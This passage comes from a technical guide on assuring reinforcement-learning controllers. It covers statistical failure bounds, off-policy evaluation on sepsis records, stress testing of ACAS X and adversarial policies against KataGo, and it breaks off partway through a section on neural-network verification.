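Every bound so far applies only to episodes drawn in the same way as the test episodes. Suppose a team expects wind on 5 per cent of drone deliveries, so it simulates 2,850 flights in calm air and 150 in strong wind. None fail, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If the operator then moves the drones to a coastal forest where 40 per cent of flights are windy, that bound no longer applies.

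The team can reuse its results by calculating a bound for each condition and weighting it by the new mix. To keep 95 per cent confidence in both bounds together, each one needs 97.5 per cent. The calm flights then give a bound of 0.13 per cent and the 150 windy flights give 2.4 per cent, so

$$0.6 \times 0.13\% + 0.4 \times 2.4\% \approx 1.05\%$$

The bound is now ten times higher, although no flight has failed. The team had always known little about strong wind, but this barely affected the bound under the old mix of conditions.

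Another way to reuse the results is to weight each flight. Windy flights were 5 per cent of the test and will be 40 per cent of operation, so each windy flight counts as 8 flights and each calm flight as 0.63. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how much information remains after weighting. Here it falls from 3,000 to about 840. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that the test left out.

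If the team does not know the future mix, it can set a limit for each condition separately. GS and colleagues did this for simulated robots, adding different amounts of noise to the sensors and actuators and running 10,000 episodes in each setting. An episode failed if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. In one task a robot had to reach a goal, and the best policy gave these results:

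| Noise | Failure rate | Upper bound | Result at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Actuators, 10% | 3.0% | 3.4% | Pass |
| Sensors, 5% | 38.9% | 40.0% | Fail |
| Sensors, 10% | 67.4% | 68.5% | Fail |

If just one episode in ten had 5 per cent sensor noise and the rest had none, the overall failure rate would be about 6.5 per cent, which is over the limit. A buyer who tested only with perfect sensors would have accepted this policy.

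The result also depends heavily on the safety budget. Training had limited the average cost to 25 per episode, but the test allowed each episode up to 100. Across nine settings with small bounded disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3.3 per cent with a budget of 100 and 47.5 per cent with a budget of 25. Both figures are correct for their budgets. The budget should come from the hazard analysis, but nothing in these benchmark tasks connects a cost of 100 to a harm.

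The episodes must also be independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator for each episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. A team that flies 3,000 missions through the same three simulated forests has learned a lot about how the controller performs there, but may know little about how it would perform in a fourth. The team also cannot count the timesteps of a flight as separate trials.

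### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers rarely train just one policy. Suppose they train 20, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time, and test each one on 100 episodes. A given candidate has a clean record with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 20 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{100})^{20} \approx 99.99\%$$

If the developers report only the winner's record, it will look flawless although the policy is no better than the others.

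Testing several candidate controllers and selecting one with a clean run can make the confidence bound badly wrong. When a project tests only one candidate, a clean run of 100 episodes supports a failure rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if it tests 20 candidates that each actually fail in 3 per cent of episodes, the chance that at least one has a clean run, and so of a false claim, is about 62 per cent instead of the stated 5 per cent.

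The simplest remedy is to choose a policy using one set of episodes, freeze it, and then test it on new ones. New episodes are easy to generate in a simulator, but the team must draw them from the full operating conditions and count every episode, whatever the result. A retrained policy needs another new set, as with AMLAS-RL's withheld verification plan. When new episodes are hard to obtain, the team can instead correct for the number of candidate policies. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5 per cent risk by 20 roughly doubles the episodes needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000, from 2,995 to 5,989 per candidate.

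The same issue arises when a team fits a safety certificate to its test results. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample complete runs of a policy and fit a function that marks the region of states from which the policy behaves safely. Their guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a method for bounding how often a solution fitted to samples will fail on new ones. If the function has $d$ adjustable parameters and $k$ of $N$ runs violate the constraints, the violation rate is below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ when

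$$\binom{k+d-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

When there are no violations, this reduces to the zero-failure rule for one parameter, but for ten parameters it gives the same bound as an ordinary test with nine failures. The extra parameters weaken the bound because the team chose them to fit the same runs that it uses as evidence.

Prashant and Easwaran used 1,000 runs to estimate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the probability of a violation is between 9 and 18 per cent for a simulated four-legged robot and between 10 and 15 per cent for a cart balancing a pole. They assume the sampled runs represent deployment. A developer can use the certificate to see where the policy is unreliable, which a plain failure count would not show, but an upper bound of 15 per cent or more would be too high to justify deployment in most safety-critical uses.

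### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule does not use any prior knowledge about the policy. A team may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a simple backup system that it has verified by conventional means. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with test results, but they normally need a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which few engineers could justify.

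Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is stricter than the limit $p$ the test must demonstrate. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After $n$ episodes without failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is at least

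$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In this worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a failure rate barely above $p$, where the excess is hardest to detect. For the drone's limit of 1 in 1,000 and an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives the following numbers of clean flights for 95 per cent confidence.

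| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues compared self-driving cars with human drivers in the United States, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under classical statistics, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer needs 69 million such miles, and one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise suggests that taking prior confidence into account could make testing feasible where that confidence is high.

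Assuming $\theta = 0.9$ removes over 2,000 test flights, but this reduction is only as well justified as the prior confidence itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to meet their goal. Few learned controllers have such a record, so the justification for a high $\theta$ will usually have to come from the protection around the network.

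Prior evidence also counts for less when the policy changes. Suppose the first version of a car has completed its 69 million miles and the company releases an update. If the assessor is certain that the update is no less safe, it needs no further driving. At 99 per cent certainty, the update needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for confidence in the engineering goal. A developer who had retrained the network would struggle to justify 99 per cent certainty.

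Doubts about independence can be even more damaging. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, allowed for some probability that the outcome of one decision affects the next. As the failure-free run got longer, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell, eventually to zero. A very long failure-free run may mean that the system is reliable or that conditions stayed easy throughout the test, and extending the run without failures cannot rule out the second explanation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence can keep growing when the record contains some failures, presumably because those failures are evidence that the test reached difficult conditions.

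Records should also distinguish types of failure. The software in Salako and Muhammad's example either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one calculation, the software made one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. When the analysis recorded the type of mistake, restoring 95 per cent confidence required about 10 trillion further correct decisions. Analyses that counted only "failures" required about a thousandth as many, even though they also used worst-case assumptions.

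### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Zhao and colleagues recall a long-standing objection that some targets, which its proponents called "ultra-high reliability", are too strict for any feasible amount of failure-free operation to demonstrate. The three billion hours for an airliner are an example. Conservative Bayesian inference does not remove the problem, because under the prior statement above, no amount of testing can support a failure rate lower than the engineering goal. To claim one failure in a billion hours, the assessor needs grounds to believe in a rate that low before testing starts.

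A simulator could in principle run billions of hours, but its errors would then be the main source of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out an effect that would make the policy crash once every 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds one crash per million hours to the expected rate, which is a thousand times the target.

Developers can reduce the number of trials needed to test the policy by adding a backup controller. If the backup handles 99.9 per cent of the policy's failures, the policy can fail a thousand times more often for the same accident rate.

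### Logged decisions where trials are impossible

It would be unethical to test an unproven treatment policy on 2,995 patients to find out how often it does harm. Off-policy evaluation instead uses hospital records of what doctors did and what happened next to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

The usual method weights each patient in the same way as the windy flights above. If $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors gave treatment $a_t$ to a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would, the patient's weight is

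$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A patient whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen counts for more. The average weighted outcome estimates the policy's performance. This estimate is accurate if there is enough data, the probabilities are correct, and the records include everything that influenced the doctors.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried this on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. If a policy always gives the same treatment in the same state, $\pi_e$ is 1 for that treatment and 0 for the rest, so a single disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero. The average stay involved 13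 decisions. If doctors had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only about 1 per cent of patients with stays of that length would keep a nonzero weight.

On average, 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had nonzero weight under the learned policy. These patients were also unusual, averaging 3.7 decisions per stay. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

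One of the estimators ranked never treating anyone as the best policy. Its estimate for that policy counted only patients who had received neither treatment, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. The learned policy tended to make a related mistake, recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because many such patients in the records died after aggressive treatment and almost none went without it.

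Later work has the same difficulty. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used the records of 44,894 patients to evaluate treatments for preventing blood clots after a stroke, but reported an effective sample size of only 93.6. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 from 500 patients. A single patient carried nearly all the weight, so the estimate was little more than that patient's outcome.

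The doctors' probabilities are also unknown, so analysts have to estimate them. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used four models of how doctors choose treatments to evaluate the AI Clinician, the sepsis system to which a team had applied AMLAS. It also proposes a fifth kind of model, based on typical patients, which lets clinicians see where the estimate comes from. None of these models can correct for doctors responding to something that nobody recorded, such as how a patient looked. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the AI Clinician's developers accept that analysts can infer little where the policy and the doctors differ.

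That is a serious limitation, because the differences are the reason to deploy a new policy. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies close to current practice, restricting them to treatments that doctors have often used, and always examining the weights. They also suggest letting the policy offer several acceptable treatments, so that more patients count toward the estimate. In an assurance case, off-policy evaluation is useful for rejecting a poor policy or proposing a small change for a clinical trial. It cannot replace the trial, and any result should be reported with its effective sample size.

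### A deployment rule calibrated on other policies

The methods so far judge a policy by its own episodes or by records of similar decisions. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) judges it partly by how well a prediction method has worked on other policies. The paper tests this approach on two simulated plants: a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the conditions expected in operation.

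The method first runs the candidate in conditions where it seems close to failing, which took an average of 152 simulated runs. From the results, a neural network predicts a risk score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. A safety margin $q$ is then added to the score, and the rule is:

- Deploy the policy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$.
- Refuse it if $\hat p > 0.05$.
- Otherwise abstain and use a conventional controller.

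The margin comes from 500 calibration policies that Jang and colleagues had already classified as safe or unsafe. Each unsafe policy receives an error of $1 - \hat p$, so an unsafe policy that looked safe has a large error, and every safe policy receives an error of zero. The margin is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. This technique, conformal risk control, guarantees under certain assumptions that

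$$P(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 0.10$$

This guarantee limits the share of all candidates that are both deployed and unsafe. An operator is more likely to want the share of deployed policies that are unsafe, which can be much higher. If the rule deploys 20 of 100 candidates and 10 of those are unsafe, the guarantee holds although half of the deployed policies are dangerous. Jang and colleagues report that 4.4 per cent of deployed policies were unsafe. This figure is more useful, but it was measured in their simulations and the guarantee does not cover it. Their coverage of 88.6 per cent counts every definite answer, including refusals, so it is not the share of policies that the rule deployed.

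The margin $q$ also depends on how many calibration policies are unsafe. If fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero and so is $q$. The rule then never abstains, and the guarantee means little because deploying every policy would release an unsafe one less than 10 per cent of the time. If 50 or more are unsafe and the network misses enough of them, $q$ rises above 0.05 and the rule can't deploy any policy.

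The guarantee also assumes that policies are exchangeable, meaning that the candidate is like a random draw from the same pool as the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues built their pool from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds. A real candidate is seldom a random draw, because developers tune it, compare it with others and submit the best, or train it with an algorithm not used for the pool. If a team submits 20 policies and deploys the one with the lowest predicted risk, this choice favours policies whose risk the network underestimates. The paper lists selection of policies as a violation of the assumption.

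The results also depend on the operating conditions. When these differed from the agreed conditions by 10 per cent, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. When they differed by 30 per cent, the share reached 19.4 per cent, or 9.2 per cent if the team kept recalibrating.

The method also takes far more than 152 runs in total, because that number covers only the search on one candidate. Jang and colleagues recommend at least 500 runs to classify each calibration policy, so 500 policies require at least 250,000 runs, in addition to training the policies. This much computation makes sense only for an organisation that has to judge many similar policies.

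A single frozen policy can be tested more directly. If 59 runs drawn at random from the expected conditions all succeed, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in less than 5 per cent of runs under those conditions. With 124 runs, the team can reach the same conclusion with up to two failures. This test doesn't require exchangeable policies, and its result applies to the policy that will be deployed. It gives less information about where the policy fails, so the team would do well to run a targeted search too, and to exclude those runs from the failure-rate estimate because they are chosen for their difficulty.

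## Searching for failures

A statistical test measures how often a controller fails in ordinary use, but it is a poor way to find out whether and how the controller can fail. Suppose the forest drone always hits a tree when a gust arrives during a sharp left turn, which happens on 1 flight in 100,000. A test of 2,995 random flights would miss the fault 97 per cent of the time. The drone would still meet its limit of 1 failure in 1,000 flights, but the fault would be worth finding because it might be easy to fix and could become common at a windier site.

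A search uses the result of each simulated flight to choose the conditions for the next, so it can find such a fault much sooner.

### Falsification

Falsification searches for a counterexample, an episode that violates a requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees than formal verification, because it can show that a controller violates a requirement but cannot prove that the controller always meets it.

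A plain pass or fail gives the search little to work with, since a flight that clears a tree by 1 cm counts the same as one that stays 5 m away. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides a numerical margin instead. The margin is positive if the episode meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the drone's separation limit, where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle at step $t$, the margin is

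$$\rho = \min_t \,(d_t - 0.25)$$

If the distances on a short flight are 1.10, 0.60, 0.31 and 0.90 m, the margin is 0.06 m, set by the smallest distance. For any requirement that must always hold, the margin is the smallest value over the flight. For one that must hold at some point, such as reaching the delivery target, it is the largest. When several requirements apply together, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins, so engineers first have to put them on a common scale to avoid comparing, for example, metres with metres per second.

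The search then looks for the disturbances $x$, within a realistic set $X$, that make the margin as small as possible:

$$\min_{x \in X} \rho(x)$$

The search simulates a flight and calculates the margin. It then changes the gusts or sensor errors and tries again, favouring changes that lower the margin. A flight with a negative margin is a counterexample. RL-STPA's perturbation tests instead step through disturbance levels the testers set beforehand.

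A search like this can get stuck. If every small change to a crosswind raises the margin, the program may stop at 0.04 m without trying a tailwind, so testers should restart it from many different conditions.

The search also needs the right objective. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for ways to make a four-legged robot fall or move dangerously, rather than ways to lower its training reward. They chose this objective because such rewards mostly measure how accurately the robot follows its commanded speed, so a robot that walks too slowly scores badly even when it is in no danger.

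### Adaptive stress testing

The episode with the lowest margin may be too unlikely to matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid every such crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

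Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The method solves this by reinforcement learning with the roles reversed. The learner chooses the disturbances, and the controller under test is part of its environment. The learner receives three kinds of reward:

- At each step, it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is lower for less likely disturbances.
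- If the episode ends in a failure, it receives a bonus $R_E$.
- If the episode ends without one, it loses the miss distance $d$, a measure of how close the episode came to failing.

Adding log-likelihoods is the same as multiplying likelihoods, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh the low likelihood of the disturbances that cause a failure. For example, if a calm flight has a total log-likelihood of −5 and misses the tree by 2 m, its score is −7. A crash with a log-likelihood of −40 then ranks higher only if the bonus is above 33.

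Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, much as a buyer might receive a vendor's policy, although ACAS X is not a neural network. Their learner controlled the simulator through its random seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes this choice to the complexity of the simulator, which contains sensor, aircraft and pilot models. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure the search finds.

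Each search started from fixed positions and ran up to 2,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, or 1,000 between three. The two-aircraft starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data. The learner could vary how the pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed the system's advice, after five seconds for the first advice and three seconds for later advice. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

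The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting conditions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the lower aircraft began to climb towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting coordination messages led the system to give all three the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, so its rediscovery is evidence that the method finds real faults.

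The 18 per cent does not measure collision risk. In a random simulation of about six million encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, roughly a thousandth of that rate. The likelihoods also depend on the model of pilots' behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer than in their model, because it omits the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

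A variant of the method runs two systems in parallel and looks for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions that ACAS X had and its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. A search for the reverse, near collisions that TCAS had and ACAS X avoided, found 39. After retraining a policy, a developer could use the same technique to look for situations that the old version handled better.

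The single most likely failure may not belong to the most common type, because many slightly less likely failures of another type can together pose a larger risk. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck, whereas nearly all earlier demonstrations had used simple academic software. They used adaptive stress testing and a generative model trained to produce a diverse set of failures. Both methods found simulated collisions when vehicles merged or cut in, but random simulation did not. A statistical analysis then sorted the collisions into common types and identified the moments that most affected the outcome, which gives developers something to fix.

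### Importance sampling

The team also needs to know how often a failure will occur to judge whether it matters. Importance sampling estimates this frequency by simulating a rare condition more often than it occurs and then correcting for the difference.

Suppose a strong gust hits the drone on 1 flight in 1,000 and causes a crash one time in five, and that all other flights are safe. The true crash rate is 1 in 5,000. If the team simulates 2,000 random flights, it has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no crash at all. Instead, it puts a gust in half of the flights. It then weights the flights as it did for the windier coastal forest, dividing each condition's real probability by its simulated one:

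| Condition | Real probability | Simulated probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| No gust | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

If 200 of the 1,000 gusty flights crash, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.002}{2{,}000} = 0.0002$$

which is the correct answer of 1 in 5,000. The standard error is about 7 per cent of the estimate. Random simulation would need about 1.1 million flights to be as precise.

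This precision can be misleading. Suppose low sun also blinds the drone's camera on 1 flight in 100, never together with a gust, and causes a crash one time in ten. The true crash rate is then 1.2 in 1,000, six times as high. But the team has tuned its simulation to produce gusts, and low sun appears on only 1 simulated flight in 10,000. There is a 98 per cent chance that none of the 2,000 flights crashes because of the sun, in which case the team reports about 1 in 5,000 with the same small standard error. In the other 2 per cent of cases, one such crash carries a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate above 5 per cent. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, even though almost every individual result is badly wrong.

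The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on the weights of the sampled flights. A partial remedy is to draw a tenth of the flights from the real mix of conditions, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. But in 2,000 flights, the team would still have about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no crash in low sun. To reduce that chance, the team would need to run more flights or think to test low sun specifically.

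Newer methods learn where to sample. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) starts with a generative model of test inputs and the resulting system behaviour, and shifts it towards examples with a high danger score $s$. In the usual form of exponential tilting, the probability of each example is multiplied by $e^{\lambda s}$ and rescaled, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift. The probability of drawing a failure $F$ becomes

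$$P_{\text{tilted}}(F) = P(F)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda s} \mid F]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda s}]}$$

Suppose failures occur once in 1,000 flights, and the tilting factor averages ten times higher for failing flights than for others. The tilted model then produces a failure about once in 100 flights. Tilting makes failures harder to find if the margin or score that guides the search ranks harmless flights above dangerous ones.

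### Trained opponents against superhuman Go programs

Work on the board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a policy can perform extremely well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit almost every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, a neural network meant only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

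The adversary used about 14 per cent as much training computation as KataGo and won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against it. KataGo was using 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead, and at that setting it is much stronger than any human player. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

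People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Once it was public, one of the researchers, a Go expert, exploited it without help from a computer and won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developers had added to its training. The second was nine rounds in which Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to resist it. The third was a Go program they built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They trained an adversary against each defended program. The table gives results for the ring attack, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the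 research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and one newly trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. But protection against known attacks did not extend to new ones. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits without using a ring.

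### What carries over to physical control

The Go adversary was trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses, whereas a gust of wind occurs regardless of them. The adversary's 97 per cent win rate therefore does not indicate how often a drone will crash. The rules of Go are also exact, so an attack that works in training works in a real game, while a simulated crash may come from an error in the simulator. The analogy is closer when a machine faces people who gain from its mistakes, as when an interceptor chases a drone flown by a human pilot.

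Good average results do not rule out a weakness that appears only under particular conditions. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a controller that had been used in an underground robotics competition and was among the most robust available. They trained an adversary to choose small errors in the robot's orientation readings, awkward speed commands and pushes. Sequences of these made the controller fail in simulation. The team could control the pushes only in simulation, so they left them out when testing the real robot, but sequences of the other disturbances still destabilised it, even on flat ground.

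The team limited the attacks to realistic magnitudes, since a force of 10,000 newtons would topple any 50 kg robot, however good its controller. The adversary still tended to switch between extreme values from one step to the next, unlike real sensor errors, so the team also penalised abrupt changes. A smooth sequence within realistic limits can still be extremely unlikely, so the experiment shows that the controller can fail in this way but not how often it would.

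The experience with KataGo also applies to repairs. Developers can retrain a controller on the failures a search has found, as Shi and colleagues did, but replaying those failures tests only whether the policy resists old attacks. They need to run a new search against the retrained policy.

Confirming a failure on the real machine takes time, and many simulated failures do not occur on it. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a few real tests to correct the simulator's predictions locally, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real test. For example, if the simulator overestimates the drone's margin by 0.1 m in several crosswind tests, the method becomes more likely to test similar crosswinds next. Across driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other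 adaptive methods.

### Coverage of states and episodes

Coverage measures help a team that has found several failures judge whether it has looked everywhere. They divide the possible tests into cells and count how many cells the team's tests have reached. Cells based on states might combine the drone's speed, its distance from the nearest tree and the wind. Reaching every cell is weak evidence that the search was complete, because a gust before a turn and a gust after it can take the drone through the same cells with different results.

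Measuring coverage of whole episodes captures the order of events but soon becomes impractical. With ten strengths, ten directions and ten possible times, there are 1,000 kinds of single gust, a million ordered pairs and a billion triples.

Search methods therefore use coverage mainly to decide where to look next. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult tasks and, if they reveal no failures, spreads its tests evenly. Once it finds a failure, it uses that location to guide later tests, which works best if failures cluster. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quality-diversity search for policies that interact with other players. Such a search keeps the most damaging situation it finds in each of many categories, so the results aren't dominated by one severe weakness. Unlike the Go attack, it doesn't require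 training an adversary.

These results support diverse searching, but none shows that a high coverage score predicts few undiscovered failures. To check this directly, a team could take a policy whose failures it already knows, generate many test suites of equal size, and see whether the suites with higher coverage scores expose more of those failures. Until a coverage measure passes such a check on similar controllers, the team should use it in an assurance case to show which conditions it has neglected, and should not present a high score as evidence of safety.

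### When a search finds nothing

When a search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the algorithm had failed to find one. In the Go experiments, three intermediate versions of KataGo looked misleadingly robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that those versions were no more robust than the last version.

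A team can plant faults to measure how often a search misses them. It makes copies of the policy or its software with known defects, such as ignoring obstacles to the left at high speed, and gives them to testers who haven't been told the defects. The testers use the same tool, settings and computing budget as in the real search. If they find 18 of 20 planted faults, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the search finds at least 72 per cent of faults of that kind.

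Shi and colleagues ran a similar check with a simpler walking controller. They first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction, retrained the controller to resist them, and then let a new adversary push both ways. It toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes from the direction left out of the retraining. This example covers only one fairly obvious fault, but it also shows that the permitted disturbances limit what a search can find, since the first adversary could not have exposed the weakness on the other side.

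Planted faults test a search only on the kinds of failure that people think to plant. Real failures from earlier versions of the system are a useful addition because nobody designed them to be found. The known coordination fault in ACAS X happened to serve as such a test.

The assurance case can state, for example, "In 50,000 simulated flights from 200 starting conditions, with winds up to 4.5 m/s, the search found no separation below 0.31 m. With the same budget, it found 18 of 20 planted faults." The supporting record should name the policy and simulator versions, the permitted disturbances, the objective and the algorithm, and include any earlier searches that found failures. The search result supports claim 3, that the policy meets its requirements, because it makes an easily found violation less likely. It does not estimate the failure rate, which requires random flights or a properly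 weighted sample.

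## Formal checks on the network alone

However long a search for failures runs, it tries only a finite number of episodes. A network verifier is a program that can cover every input in a stated range, but only for a single-step property, which concerns the action the policy chooses and ignores what happens next. The team specifies a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. For a policy $f$, the verifier then tries to determine whether any input satisfies

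$$x \in X \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \in Y$$

An input in $X$ that violates the property is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds for all of $X$, including untested inputs.

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its policy calculates a score for going forward ($y_0$), left ($y_1$) and right ($y_2$), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. $X$ contains the sensor readings for this scene and all readings within a small error of them. Going forward is unsafe, so $Y$ contains every output with $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)$.

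It is easy to confuse the safe and unsafe outputs when specifying $Y$. Marzari and colleagues define $Y$ as the unsafe set, but in this example they give the condition $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which describes the safe outputs. With that condition, a verifier would report a violation for a robot that turns away and no violation for one that always drives into the obstacle. A team can avoid this error by always using $Y$ for the unsafe set and first testing each property on a policy for which the correct result is obvious.

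### Bound propagation

Most verifiers are designed mainly for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It is active when $z$ is positive and inactive when $z$ is negative. A network with two of them is enough to show how verification works:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

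Suppose the requirement is $y \le 0.8$, so the unsafe set is $y > 0.8$. The output rises with $x$ until both reach 0.5 and then stays level, so it never exceeds 0.5 and the requirement holds. Nobody can plot a real policy with dozens of inputs, so a verifier has to show that the requirement holds without a plot.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the resulting range for the output $y$ does not overlap the unsafe set, the requirement holds. Otherwise, the verifier can split the input range and try again on each piece.

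| Input range | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Range for y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Proved |
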